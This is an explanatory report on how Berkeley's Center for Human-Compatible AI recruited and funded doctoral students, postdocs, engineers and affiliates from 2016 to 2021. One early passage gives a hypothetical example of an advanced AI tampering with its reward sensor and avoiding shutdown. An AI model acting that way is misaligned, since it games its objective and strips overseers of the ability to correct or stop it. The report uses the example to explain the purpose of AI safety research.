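# How the Center for Human-Compatible AI staffed itself with doctoral students, postdocs and affiliated faculty, 2016–2021

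## What was CHAI, and how does a university center get its researchers?

The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, that works on keeping artificial intelligence under human control. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor of computer science and co-author of the widely used textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, launched it in August 2016. CHAI's launch notice, *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016), is dated 29 August. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, provided most of the initial funding, committing about $5.6 million over five years.

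The center spanned three universities from the start. Open Philanthropy named seven other professors as "co-Principal Investigators and collaborators", without saying which title each held. Three were at Berkeley: Pieter Abbeel, who works on robotics and machine learning, Anca Dragan, who studies how robots and people interact, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern were at Cornell, and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja were at Michigan. A faculty investigator is a professor who shares in running CHAI's research program.

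*Progress Report* (Russell, 2020) described CHAI's aim as reorienting AI research toward "provably beneficial" systems, which people can control even when the machines make decisions as well as humans or better. Engineers usually give a machine a fixed objective, which it pursues whether or not that objective captures what anyone wants. Russell's example is the software that selects social media posts to maximize users' "engagement", which in his view has pushed public opinion toward extremes. CHAI proposed leaving the machine uncertain about human preferences and having it learn about them from what people do. The mathematical version of this idea, the assistance game, became a main subject of the center's papers.

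This work belongs to AI safety, research meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including loss of human control over them. AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making systems pursue what people want. Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of how alignment could fail. A program that learns to play Atari games by maximizing its score becomes a very good player. A much more capable system outside a game might find that it can get the highest reward by altering the sensor that reports the reward and avoiding shutdown. This would correctly solve the problem as its designers wrote it down, but probably not in the way they intended.

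Few people worked on such problems in 2016. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, did almost all the explicit AI safety work in 2014 and together spent $1.75 million. By 2016 more than 50 organizations had some program in the area, with combined spending of perhaps $6.6 million, but the research teams were still tiny. MIRI had the largest, with seven research fellows. Google DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time researchers, and OpenAI and Google Brain about one each. Most academic funding for technical work came through grants from one nonprofit, the Future of Life Institute, and CHAI was one of two academic technical centers then taking shape. These rough estimates leave out computer scientists who worked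 on neighboring problems, such as software verification, without calling it AI safety.

### Why the funder wanted an academic center

Open Philanthropy thought a center would help build the field for three reasons. It expected that newcomers would find it much easier to learn about and discuss AI safety, and that some would make careers in it. It thought researchers already committed to the subject might be able to spend more time on it and do better work. And it hoped a well-funded center at a major university would secure the subject's place within machine learning and AI as a whole.

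The hope for standing addressed a complaint that Karnofsky had made on the funder's behalf earlier that year. He had said that a few organizations were devoted to reducing the risks, but few of their staff had substantial experience in mainstream machine learning, and mainstream researchers had little incentive to take up the subject. A doctoral program is a reasonable place to address that problem because its students take the same exams as everyone else in the department and need publications that the rest of the field respects. Russell later wrote that CHAI had aimed most of its papers at the most selective general AI conferences so that the work would not stay inside a small safety community.

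Open Philanthropy gave more reasoning than evidence for its choice. It cited its "impression", from an investigation it had not finished, that new academic centers were very common in successful efforts to build fields. We can't tell from this how many centers philanthropists have funded in fields that never grew. Much of the case rested on Russell, whom Open Philanthropy considered more focused on these risks than any comparably senior mainstream academic that it knew of. It also thought long-term funding would make it easier for him to recruit. Russell had students in mind from the beginning. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) reports a statement in which he spoke of recruiting strong doctoral students and postdocs, whom the center would train to carry on the work.

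### How a center differs from a company team

A company can hire researchers for a safety team by advertising jobs and interviewing applicants, and the new researchers can start within months. A university center can hire some staff this way, but not doctoral students, who did most of CHAI's research. A doctoral student is a researcher in training who works under one or more professors, typically for five to seven years, to earn a PhD. Academic departments admit these students and professors advise them. CHAI's recruitment page, *Work With Us*, directs undergraduates who want to study there to the ordinary Berkeley graduate programs. Applicants may mention CHAI, but the center does not review or comment on applications, and it discusses supervision only with people who have already been admitted.

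A center can offer researchers money, space, company and a shared subject. Russell listed two weekly seminars (one technical, one interdisciplinary), graduate courses on the control of AI, practice in mentoring interns, and advice from several professors and older students. One of the courses, "Human-Compatible AI", predates the center. Russell and Dragan taught it in spring 2016, and it drew in Jaime Fisac, a doctoral student who went on to write papers on assistance games. CHAI was also part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab (BAIR), the university's much larger AI group, and shared its building. According to Russell, the students valued these formal offerings less than the informal mentoring among themselves, the daily contact with the rest of BAIR, and the freedom to do research for moral reasons. Russell was describing a center he directed, but his account agrees with the advice of one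 of the students. Gleave (2020) wrote in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, a guide from his time as a doctoral student at Berkeley, that much of the value of a PhD comes from conversations with other students in the program.

CHAI also employed postdocs, who already have a PhD and hold fixed-term posts, usually working with one professor. A center can therefore add a postdoc much faster than it can produce a new PhD. CHAI offers postdocs a two-year research fellowship, renewable for a third year, and asks for a strong record of published research but does not require earlier work on the control of AI. Russell (2021) presented these fellowships as new in a June email to colleagues, *Postdoc fellowships available at Berkeley*, but the center had employed postdocs before then. CHAI's *Our People* includes one, Karthika Mohan, whom Russell mentored from 2017 to 2021.

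A research engineer turns research ideas into working software. Gleave saw this as a separate skill from choosing good questions and designing experiments. Gleave thought a university was a poor place to learn it, because advisers care mostly about research direction and fellow students are "at best adequate engineers". An affiliate is a professor or other researcher who has a formal link to CHAI but whose job is elsewhere or in another department. Affiliates can give talks, write papers with students and help advise them, and CHAI does not have to pay their salaries.

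### Getting in

Someone who wanted to work on AI safety at Berkeley applied in the autumn to start the following autumn, usually to the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Sciences (EECS). UC Berkeley's *About the Program* lists the department's application requirements as transcripts, letters of recommendation, a résumé, a statement of purpose and a personal history. BAIR's admissions committee, which included several CHAI investigators, handled most of the applications relevant to CHAI. According to Russell, a growing number of the committee's applicants named the center in their statements.

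Gleave, who had helped with admissions, wrote that graduate students in AI typically screen the files first, then pass a shortlist to the professors whom each applicant has named or who work on related topics. One of his Berkeley colleagues read 120 applications in a year, spending about eight minutes on each file of 20 or 30 pages. Top programs decide on the basis of research experience, as shown by publications and letters. Gleave thought an applicant with no publications was "extremely unlikely" to get into one of the top five. He wrote that applying to work on beneficial AI is mostly like applying in any other area of computer science. So an applicant drawn to CHAI by a wish to make AI safe still needed a research record.

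According to *Admitted to Berkeley?* (2018), a blog post by a Berkeley doctoral student, the department as a whole had accepted roughly 5 percent of applicants a few years earlier, and the rate for AI had since fallen below 3 percent. The AI figure came from statistics the student had seen from Trevor Darrell, BAIR's director.

With so many applicants, CHAI's intake was limited by the number of professors willing and able to take a student. The Computing Research Association's guide *How are PhD applications reviewed?* explains that admission decisions can depend on current funding and on how many new students the faculty can take, as well as on merit. A professor may take students one year and not the next. For example, Emma Pierson, a Berkeley professor, says on CHAI's people page that she will take doctoral students in fall 2025 and asks applicants to mention her name.

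If a professor can supervise twelve students at once and each stays six years, two places open each year, however many good people apply. A grant can pay for more students, but it doesn't give an adviser more time to supervise them, so a center that wants to grow quickly has to find more advisers. In fall 2020, six new doctoral students joined CHAI to work with Russell and Dragan, which Russell called a record.

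Affiliates relax this limit less than one might expect from their number. Under UC Berkeley's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024), regular EECS faculty can advise a doctoral student alone, but faculty affiliated with the department can only co-advise. A professor from another Berkeley department needs special permission, which requires that nobody in EECS has the right expertise. Someone from another university needs both permission and a Berkeley co-adviser. Investigators at Cornell and Michigan could therefore add students through their own departments, but could not take on more at Berkeley without meeting these conditions. The handbook was published after 2016–2021, so some details may have been different then.

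### From adviser to job

Accounts differ on how soon a student should settle on an adviser. UC Berkeley EECS assigns a temporary adviser to any new student without one and expects a permanent choice by the end of the second semester. Its handbook describes the first year as a time for exploring and says that most students find an adviser with little difficulty. *Admitted to Berkeley?*, a blog post giving one student's view of the department's most crowded field, advises students to get a firm, unqualified commitment from the professor before accepting the offer, especially if the professor is famous, and to start research on the first day. The post was probably the safer guide for someone hoping to work with Russell or Abbeel, since the handbook covers the whole of a large department. Either way, a student who cannot find a permanent adviser has to leave the program.

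The department commits to supporting doctoral students for as long as they make good progress. After the first year, that support is usually a paid research appointment, and the adviser is the first person a student turns to about funding.

In UC Berkeley's description of the formal steps, the student first takes courses and passes an oral preliminary examination. A panel of professors scores it out of ten, and six is a pass. A student who fails twice needs the adviser's support to try a third time. The qualifying examination, set at the level of a third-year student, tests whether the candidate knows a research area well enough to produce a dissertation in it. The student then writes a thesis proposal, does the research, gives a public talk and completes the dissertation. The department considers five and a half to six years normal for the whole process.

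Students can change direction partway through a doctorate. Rohin Shah came to Berkeley to work on programming languages and began a doctorate on program synthesis, in which software writes other software. He moved to the center in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI mattered, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. CHAI thus gained an experienced student without waiting for an admissions round.

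Dylan Hadfield-Menell's doctorate shows the later stages. The first paper on assistance games, with him as lead author, came out online in June 2016, two months before the center opened. Russell, Dragan and Abbeel jointly advised him, and all three co-authored that paper and two more with him in 2017. Academic job candidates present their thesis work to a hiring department in a job talk. Hadfield-Menell used his to discuss the risks of misaligned AI and CHAI's alternative, and MIT offered him an assistant professorship. As far as Russell knew, no major university had hired anyone on the basis of such a talk before.

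Students attracted by the center itself came later. The first who could apply after its launch did so in late 2016 and arrived in autumn 2017, a year into a five-year grant. At the department's normal pace, they would finish in 2023. Adam Gleave started in 2017 and finished in 2023.

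## What did the 2016 grant and later money pay for?

The launch grant of $5,555,550 averaged about $1.11 million a year over five years. According to Open Philanthropy, Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later roughly $7 million a year. That average was between 56 and 74 percent of the first-year estimate and about a sixth of the later one.

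Russell already had some money for his own research and his students. The Future of Life Institute had given about $340,000, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, about $280,000. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity, had promised $1.5 million over ten years. Most of this money was committed or soon would be. Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but Open Philanthropy considered those grants very competitive and set the size of its own grant without waiting for the decision. It knew of no other funder likely to offer substantial money soon, and it understood that Russell would not announce a center without such funding. So CHAI would probably not have opened in 2016 without Open Philanthropy's grant.

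Open Philanthropy did not say how the money was to be split among students, postdocs, staff and professors. Berkeley's published rates allow a rough estimate of what the grant could have paid for.

### What a student costs

The estimate below uses rates for 2020–21, near the end of the grant, so it slightly overstates costs in the earlier years.

The University of California Office of the President (UCOP) sets a ten-step pay scale for students who work as researchers. In October 2020, UCOP's *Graduate Student Researcher Fiscal Year Salary Scale* ran from $42,729 to $83,727 for full-time work. Students usually work half time during the academic year. If they work full time for the three summer months, they earn 62.5 percent of the full-time annual rate. At the fifth step, which is assumed here, that is $36,771.

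The grant or appointment that pays a student also has to cover tuition. In 2020–21, UCOP charged academic graduate students $11,442 in tuition and a $1,128 student services fee. The total of $12,570 was up slightly from $12,240 in 2015–16. Berkeley's support for doctoral students also includes health insurance and campus fees. A budgeting example from UCSF, the university's San Francisco campus, lists $17,933 for a student's tuition remission at 2019 levels, so the estimate includes another $5,400 for these extras. The estimate also uses UCSF's rates for employee benefits, 1 percent of pay for a student and 23 percent for a postdoc.

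Postdocs pay no tuition. From March 2020, the lowest salary on UCOP's *Postdoctoral Scholar Experience-Based Salary/Stipend Minimum Fiscal Year Salary Scale* was $53,460, for someone with less than a year's experience. CHAI may well have paid more.

Universities then add overhead, a percentage for buildings and administration. UCOP's *UC Facilities and Administrative (F&A, Indirect) Cost Rates* (2025) lists Berkeley's negotiated rate for on-campus research as 57 percent from 2015–16 to 2019–20 and 59 percent in 2020–21. UC Irvine, under the same kind of agreement, charges no overhead on students' tuition and fees, according to its *Graduate Student Fees and Tuition Remission*. The estimate assumes Berkeley did the same.

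CHAI's main funder probably paid much less than the negotiated rate for overhead. Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities to 10 percent of direct costs. The policy is undated and may not have applied in 2016, but the odd size of the launch grant suggests a similar limit. A grant with $5 million for direct costs and a tenth of its total for overhead would come to $5,555,556, $6 more than CHAI got.

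| Estimated cost for one year, 2020–21 | Doctoral student | Postdoc |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $36,771 | $53,460 |
| Benefits | $368 | $12,296 |
| Tuition and student services fee | $12,570 | – |
| Allowance for health insurance and campus fees | $5,400 | – |
| Cost before overhead | $55,109 | $65,756 |
| Total with 10% overhead | $60,620 | $72,332 |
| Total with 59% overhead, except on tuition and fees | $77,021 | $104,552 |

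UCSF's own totals before overhead were $58,608 for a student and $65,062 for a postdoc. These totals are close to the estimates here, but they are not a fully independent check because the estimates use some of UCSF's numbers.

At about $60,600 a year per student, the whole launch grant would have paid for about 92 student-years, enough for 18 students at a time for five years or about 15 six-year doctorates. At Berkeley's full overhead rate, it would have paid for 72 student-years. The pay step matters about as much. With 10 percent overhead, the grant would have paid for 112 student-years at the bottom of the scale and 71 at the top. These are all upper limits, because the center had other people and activities to pay for. If half the grant went to students, it could have supported about nine at a time.

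Nonresident tuition added $15,102 a year to the cost of a student from outside California. US citizens and permanent residents can normally avoid it after the first year by becoming California residents, and UC Berkeley EECS expects them to do so. International students on ordinary student visas can't do this, so they owe it until they advance to candidacy after the qualifying examination, when the university may waive it for three years. An international student who advances at the end of the third year therefore costs an extra $45,306 before overhead, which is most of the cost of funding a student for another year.

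Open Philanthropy said it funded a center to bring new people into the field, and that is the better reason for a center to prefer students to postdocs. Cost is a weak reason, because with 10 percent overhead, a postdoc on the minimum salary cost only about a fifth more than a student and already had a PhD.

### Students the center did not have to pay for

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended CHAI to its donors. Its *Center for Human-Compatible AI* describes the center as "funding and training 25-30 PhD students" in the 2020–21 academic year. At the estimated rate, 25 students would have cost about $1.5 million that year, more than a full year of the launch grant, so other money must have paid for some of them.

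Some of the doctoral students' funding probably came from teaching. Berkeley requires its EECS doctoral students to teach and pays them for it. An adviser short of money may suggest that a student teach more than required. If the university covers a student's pay, tuition and fees for one semester, the adviser saves a little over a third of the yearly cost in grant money. UC Berkeley EECS warns that extra teaching can slow a student's research. A summer internship also saves the adviser money, because the company pays the student's summer salary.

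Outside fellowships save more without taking the student away from research. The Hertz Foundation, a private charity, supports doctoral students in science and engineering for up to five years. The US Department of Defense runs the National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate (NDSEG) fellowship, which lasts up to three years. Both pay a stipend and help with tuition. If a student wins three years of full support and takes six years to finish, the adviser's grants have to cover only the other three. At the rates above, that saves about $180,000, enough to support another student for three years.

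Open Philanthropy also funded individual doctoral students in machine learning through its AI Fellowship. If a CHAI student won a fellowship, that money supported the center's work but was not part of Open Philanthropy's grants to the center.

Professors could also use their own research grants, as Russell did with his money from DARPA and the Future of Life Institute. For these reasons, dividing CHAI's grants by its number of students would greatly understate the cost of training each one. It would also attribute to the grants some students whom Berkeley would have admitted and supported anyway.

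### Hiring through a nonprofit

Some of the money meant for CHAI went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate nonprofit that started in February 2017 and hires people to help researchers who work on threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. BERI (2017) argued in its grant proposal that a small nonprofit could do this faster than a university. It could try several contractors on short projects, typically for two months, before offering anyone longer work. It could also make funding decisions quickly, and it had few restrictions on what it could fund.

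CHAI had already used BERI in this way. The center arranged its first workshop at short notice and outside office hours, when Berkeley's staff were unavailable, so BERI hired an event coordinator. BERI also lent CHAI a web developer while the center was still trying to hire one through the university. Smitha Milli, who was about to start her doctorate at Berkeley, had built and managed the center's website. She wrote that BERI's developer usually finished requests the same day, which left her more time to learn about AI and AI safety. BERI chose these examples to support a funding request, but they are specific, and one of the testimonials came from a Berkeley staff member.

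The proposal also dealt with incentives. Tasks such as tidying code for public release don't do much for the careers of young academics, who need papers, but they can help a contractor who wants a job in industry. BERI's first priority for CHAI was a machine learning engineer, whose tasks would include reproducing existing research results and measuring how well different algorithms worked. It also wanted to offer a Python developer, an event coordinator, an illustrator and someone to typeset papers.

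Open Philanthropy gave BERI the $403,890 it had requested to cover a year and a half. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates the award to July 2017. Open Philanthropy explained that its impression was that academic institutions often find it difficult to spend money flexibly on support services.

This route wasn't cheap at first. BERI budgeted $241,400 for contractors to work with CHAI and $162,490 for its own core operations. The core costs were 67 percent of the contractor costs, a higher proportion than Berkeley's negotiated overhead. The comparison is a little unfair to BERI, which was setting itself up and hoped to serve other research groups with the same staff. The case for using BERI was based more on speed and flexibility than on price.

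Open Philanthropy funded the center's work twice more before 2021. In January 2019 it recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire machine learning research engineers, temporarily or permanently, to work with CHAI. It did so because conversations with professors and students had persuaded it that the center could make more progress with more engineering support. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, lists the award in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Open Philanthropy then gave BERI $705,000 over two years, including one year of support for machine learning researchers on BERI's staff and two years of support for CHAI.

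These three grants totaled $1,358,890. Over the same period, Open Philanthropy made only one further grant to the university for CHAI, of $200,000 over two years, in November 2019. It was for research by graduate students and postdocs, and was enough for a little over three student-years at the estimated rate. So from 2017 to 2019, almost all the new money went to BERI, for engineers and support staff. The launch grant could already pay for students, and BERI could hire people whom the university would have been slow to take on.

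BERI's help probably saved researchers time. BERI sent an anonymous survey to 58 people across its 14 university collaborations, and 28 replied in January 2022. They thought 35 percent of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and another 54 percent would have been slower or taken more of their time or other resources. These percentages are probably too high, because the respondents were receiving free help and judging what they would have done without it, and BERI had mostly surveyed people it had helped recently. The survey also covered much more than CHAI.

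The arrangement continued after the launch grant ended. Following earlier support in February 2022, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $500,000 over two years to cover research stipends, software and computing for CHAI's interns.

### Did the center grow as the funder expected?

Open Philanthropy began attaching numerical forecasts to its decisions in early 2016, and it made one for CHAI's launch. It gave a 50 percent chance that, two years later, the center would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of the funder's technical advisers considered reasonably good.

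Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a score for this forecast. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, explains that staff usually score a prediction when they consider renewing the grant, so someone may have scored this one around the 2021 renewal. But of the 2,850 predictions staff had made by March 2022, they had judged 743 true or false, and another 487 were overdue for scoring. Staff usually scored their own predictions.

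A score would be little help in judging the funder's skill in any case. Prieto measures accuracy with the Brier score, which for a single forecast is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A 50 percent forecast therefore scores 0.25 either way. The result would be more useful as a record of whether CHAI had grown.

The known grants suggest that CHAI spent less than the $2 million target in 2018. The launch grant provided $1.11 million a year, BERI's first grant about $270,000 and the Leverhulme Trust $150,000, for a total of about $1.5 million. CHAI could have reached the target by spending the launch grant unevenly or drawing on its professors' other grants. There is no comparable evidence on whether it met the condition about reputation, which depended on the private opinion of the funder's advisers.

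The launch grant was renewed in January 2021, about seven months before its five years ended. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley* lists the renewal at $11,955,246 over five years, after an April 2024 update, and gives its purpose as expanding research and student training. The original amount was probably about $600,000 lower. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's total support at just over $17.1 million in June 2022. If that total covers only grants made directly to the university, subtracting the two earlier grants leaves about $11.35 million for the renewal.

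The listed amount is about $2.39 million a year, a little more than twice the launch grant's yearly amount. This grant alone would take CHAI past the $2 million mark, though more than two years later than forecast. The center would still have only about a third of the $7 million a year that Russell had imagined. The timing also mattered because a student who arrived in autumn 2020 needed five or six years of support, and the launch grant had one year left.

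Pay rose steeply after 2021, partly because of the union contracts that took effect at the end of 2022, so the new money did not buy twice as many student-years. The lowest rate for a half-time student researcher was about $1,780 a month in October 2020. By October 2025 it was $2,996, according to UCOP, an increase of 68 percent.

Other donors gave much less. According to the same EA Forum summary, CHAI had received nearly $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by June 2022, so Open Philanthropy accounted for about 95 percent of what the three had given. The summary does not include the older grants to Russell or any public research money. Founders Pledge's recommendation did little to broaden this support. Founders Pledge relied on the expertise of current and former Open Philanthropy staff and disclosed that Open Philanthropy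 had given it unrelated grants, so its advice was not a fully independent judgment of the center. According to CHAI's *Spring Donations* (2021), the center received $2,330 from Founders Pledge and $17,746 from other people through its website in spring 2021, which together would have paid for one doctoral student for about four months.

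## Who worked at CHAI between 2016 and 2021, and in what roles?

Most of the people at CHAI were students or professors. In September 2020, Russell counted nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of five, plus many undergraduates and interns. About 25 of the 30 researchers were doctoral students. The professors slightly outnumbered the doctoral students, but professors also teach and run their own research groups, and many of CHAI's professors worked at other universities.

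In 2020 CHAI also had a research scientist and two research engineers, who could be counted among either the 30 researchers or the staff. Russell did not name the nine investigators. Open Philanthropy had named eight professors at the launch, including Russell, and the ninth was probably Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist whom CHAI lists among its faculty. But CHAI used titles inconsistently. CHAI (2018) called Russell its principal investigator (PI) and Dragan a co-PI. In 2019 CHAI also called Siddharth Srivastava of Arizona State University a PI, though it now lists him as an affiliate.

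### Did the number of students keep growing?

*CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022), from April 2022, repeats the 2020 headcount. The whole passage is unchanged, including a sentence about CHAI's "first four years", although the center was by then more than five years old. Russell also reported that CHAI had added one postdoc, eight affiliates and eight graduate students between mid-2020 and the end of 2021, so the report gives no reliable total for 2021.

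CHAI (2020) announced six new doctoral students on 1 September 2020: Yuxi Liu, Micah Carroll, Cassidy Laidlaw, Alex Gunning, Alyssa Dayan and Jessy Lin. Russell mentioned the six in the same report that gave the headcount of 25, so that figure almost certainly included them already, and adding them would count them twice. CHAI's people page now lists all of them except Gunning, along with three students who started in fall 2021. The total of eight matches the number in the 2022 report. Gunning may have left, or CHAI may have missed a name.

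Russell counted six students who completed their doctorates in those 18 months, but one of them, Karthika Mohan, was a postdoc. Starting with 25 students, adding the three who arrived in 2021 and subtracting the five graduates gives about 23 at the end of 2021. This estimate is rough, because 25 was a rounded number and some of the five may have left before Russell counted the students, but it suggests that the number of students had leveled off.

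The number of affiliates is also uncertain. CHAI would have had 26 by the end of 2021 if all eight were new and nobody had left. But Russell had said in 2020 that one of the eight, Brian Christian, who writes books about computing, had been affiliated with the center since early 2017.

The best evidence for earlier years is the people page, which gives dates for most doctoral students. The table includes a student in a given autumn if their doctorate had begun by then and ended in a later calendar year. The 2016 figure excludes Rohin Shah because he joined CHAI in 2017.

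| Autumn | Doctoral students with dated entries |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 7 |
| 2017 | 9 |
| 2018 | 10 |
| 2019 | 13 |
| 2020 | 15 |
| 2021 | 16 |

These figures are probably too low. The page has no usable dates for Daniel Filan, Lawrence Chan or Scott Emmons, although CHAI named Filan among the graduate students it sent to a major machine learning conference in 2018. Some of the dates may be off by a year. For example, CHAI lists Jaime Fisac as finishing in 2018, while Russell dates Fisac's PhD to 2019.

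Adding Gunning, the three undated students and three others whose dates end in 2020 brings the 2020 total from 15 to 22, close to Russell's headcount of 25. The page is therefore a fair guide to the trend, and the number of students with listed dates roughly doubled in the center's first four years. But CHAI has revised the page many times since, and people who left early may no longer be listed, which would make the early years look smaller than they were.

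### Postdocs, a research scientist and two engineers

CHAI had very few full-time researchers who had finished their training. The people page lists only one postdoc from before 2020, Mohan, who came in 2017. Justin Svegliato was the only one to join between mid-2020 and the end of 2021. The center had one or two postdocs and about 25 doctoral students. The small difference in cost between a postdoc and a doctoral student does not explain the imbalance. CHAI later hired more postdocs and now lists seven research fellows, most of whom are postdocs.

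CHAI's postdocs had trained in other research groups. Mohan came from UCLA, where her adviser was Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner known for his work on the mathematics of cause and effect. Her interests included AI safety and causal inference, or how to identify causes from data. Svegliato came from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. He has studied how to make autonomous systems comply with ethical theories, such as utilitarianism or Kantian ethics, and how they can restore safe operation after something goes wrong.

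Andrew Critch, a mathematician, was a research fellow at MIRI when he began a two-year stint at CHAI to help launch its research program, the Future of Life Institute reported. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*, he was on leave from MIRI to help start both CHAI and BERI, and he became CHAI's first research scientist in March 2018.

At CHAI, a research scientist did much of what a professor does. Russell named Critch as one of the people who advised students, along with himself, Dragan and Abbeel. In fall 2018 Critch and Russell taught a graduate course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad, humanlike abilities. The 2022 report lists at least seven papers that Critch co-wrote in which the first author was a doctoral student, at Berkeley or elsewhere. His work with students eased the shortage of supervision, although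 each student still needed a professor as formal adviser.

Cody Wild and Steven Wang were research engineers from 2018 to 2021. Wild had a master's degree in analytics and had worked in industry, including on deep learning models that detect computer viruses. Wang had worked with Dragan and Fisac as a Berkeley undergraduate on predicting what people will do, then interned at CHAI under Dylan Hadfield-Menell before joining as an engineer. Both started before Open Philanthropy's January 2019 grant for engineers.

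They wrote some software for everyone at the center. In 2019 Wang and two doctoral students, Adam Gleave and Sam Toyer, released a library of imitation learning algorithms, which train a system to copy observed behavior. CHAI said its researchers commonly used these algorithms. Because the library was shared and tested, students had less need to write and check their own versions. BERI had said that this kind of work did little for an academic career.

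The engineers also did research. Wild co-wrote Gleave's paper on adversarial policies, which showed that one program can defeat another by behaving in a way that looks random. Wild and Wang co-wrote a 2021 paper on imitation learning with Toyer, Emmons, Shah, Russell and Abbeel. CHAI evidently treated its engineers as research partners, which would have made the job more attractive to anyone who wanted to move into research.

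In September 2021, CHAI (2021) announced that three members of this small group, Mohan, Wild and Wang, were taking up new roles elsewhere. That left Critch as the only research scientist from this period on the people page, Svegliato as the only postdoc, and no research engineers.

### Staff and interns

The administrative staff had experience outside universities. Mark Nitzberg, the executive director, had founded a company that made tools for people with low vision and had worked at Amazon after it bought the company. He also headed outreach for BAIR, which gave CHAI a direct link to the larger lab. Rosie Campbell joined from the BBC's research department in October 2017 as assistant director. Caroline Jeanmaire ran partnerships from 2019 to 2021 and studied how countries might coordinate on AI safety. Here too, CHAI's staff overlapped with BERI's, since CHAI lists an assistant to Russell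 whom BERI employs.

CHAI's doctoral students supervised its interns. *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* says that interns pursued their own projects, each with a doctoral student as mentor from the start through publication, and names nine people from those two years. In May 2021, CHAI welcomed 16 interns and collaborators, its largest group to that point (CHAI, 2021). They came from universities in cities including Hong Kong, Munich and Melbourne, and doctoral students mentored them online.

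Internships did not depend on the number of professors in the way that doctoral places did, but supervising interns took up students' time. Russell said mentors had told him that the work improved their management skills and advanced their own research, but he was addressing people outside the center and gave no figures. If each student had supervised only one of the 16 newcomers, most of the perhaps 23 to 25 students would have had to take part.

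### What an affiliate did

CHAI lists 30 affiliates, some of whom joined after 2021. Thirteen work mainly outside computing, in fields that include philosophy, law, economics, psychology and sociology. Affiliates do not seem to have had any fixed duties, and they varied widely in how much they did with the students.

Dawn Song and Jacob Steinhardt were among the most involved. Song works on computer security and machine learning, and Steinhardt on making machine learning systems reliable. Both were Berkeley professors and the main advisers of Dan Hendrycks, a doctoral student from 2018 to 2022. They co-authored all four papers that the 2022 report lists with Hendrycks as first author. CHAI affiliates who were also regular members of the computer science faculty, as Song was, could supervise a student without a co-adviser.

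Jakob Foerster, an affiliate who studies how several AI agents learn together, worked with students from farther away. He was at Facebook before he became a professor at Oxford. In 2021 he published two papers with Michael Dennis, a CHAI doctoral student, including one about agents that have to cooperate with partners they have never trained with. Another affiliate, Moritz Hardt, wrote two papers about online platforms that year with the doctoral student Smitha Milli.

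Other affiliates were connected to CHAI through teaching. The philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday taught a course called "Foundations for Beneficial AI" with Russell in spring 2020. The economist Shachar Kariv taught it with them but is not among the affiliates on the people page, so teaching the course did not necessarily make someone an affiliate. Michael Littman, a Brown University professor and expert on reinforcement learning, gave a seminar on designing rewards that lead machines to cooperate.

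Several people became affiliated with CHAI through visits. Vincent Corruble of Sorbonne University visited for three months to study the risks of an AI that anticipates and satisfies every human need (CHAI, 2019). CHAI later announced Tom Lenaerts of the Université Libre de Bruxelles as a visiting scholar. He and Dennis, a student, used game theory to study commitments between players who can partly detect each other's intentions.

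Christian went to seminars and workshops while writing his book *The Alignment Problem*. Russell, Shah and another doctoral student, Rachel Freedman, gave him detailed technical feedback on it. The center's help to Christian is much better documented than any help he gave its students, though the book brought their field to a wider public.

The number of affiliates is therefore a poor guide to how much supervision or research CHAI had available. Counting affiliates' papers can also make the center's output look larger than it was. Russell included two 2021 conference papers from Srivastava's group in Arizona in the list of CHAI publications, although neither had a Berkeley co-author. CHAI also has a separate category for "affiliated graduate students", which includes Pulkit Verma, the first author of one of the papers, who did his doctorate under Srivastava.

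### Michigan, Cornell and the moves to Princeton

CHAI described its groups at Michigan and Cornell as branches of the center. At Michigan, Michael Wellman studied markets and game theory, including the effect of automated trading on financial stability, and Satinder Singh Baveja worked on reinforcement learning. At Cornell, Bart Selman worked on planning and automated reasoning, and Joseph Halpern worked on subjects including causality.

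The branches seem to have worked mostly on their own. Russell called them "satellite groups" and left their work out of the 2020 report's list of specific outputs. Neither progress report gives the number of students at either site. CHAI's pages list 22 Berkeley students who were probably there around the time of the 2020 headcount, so probably few, if any, of the about 25 counted were at Michigan or Cornell.

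Oliver Richardson's case also suggests that students at the branches did not automatically belong to the center. Richardson was at Cornell and wrote a paper with Halpern that appeared in early 2021. That May, CHAI announced that he was joining as a "collaborator", and he was to work with Gleave at Berkeley. If Halpern's students had counted as members, Richardson would not have needed to join.

CHAI's cognitive scientists also left Berkeley. Griffiths, who builds mathematical models of how people think, was the only psychologist among the founding investigators. He and Lombrozo moved to Princeton, where Lombrozo was due to start in July 2018. CHAI kept both on its faculty list, which still gives Lombrozo's position as Berkeley professor. Their field mattered to the center because a machine that learns people's preferences from their behavior needs a realistic model of how people act. If the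 model assumes that people always act rationally, the machine will interpret their mistakes as preferences.

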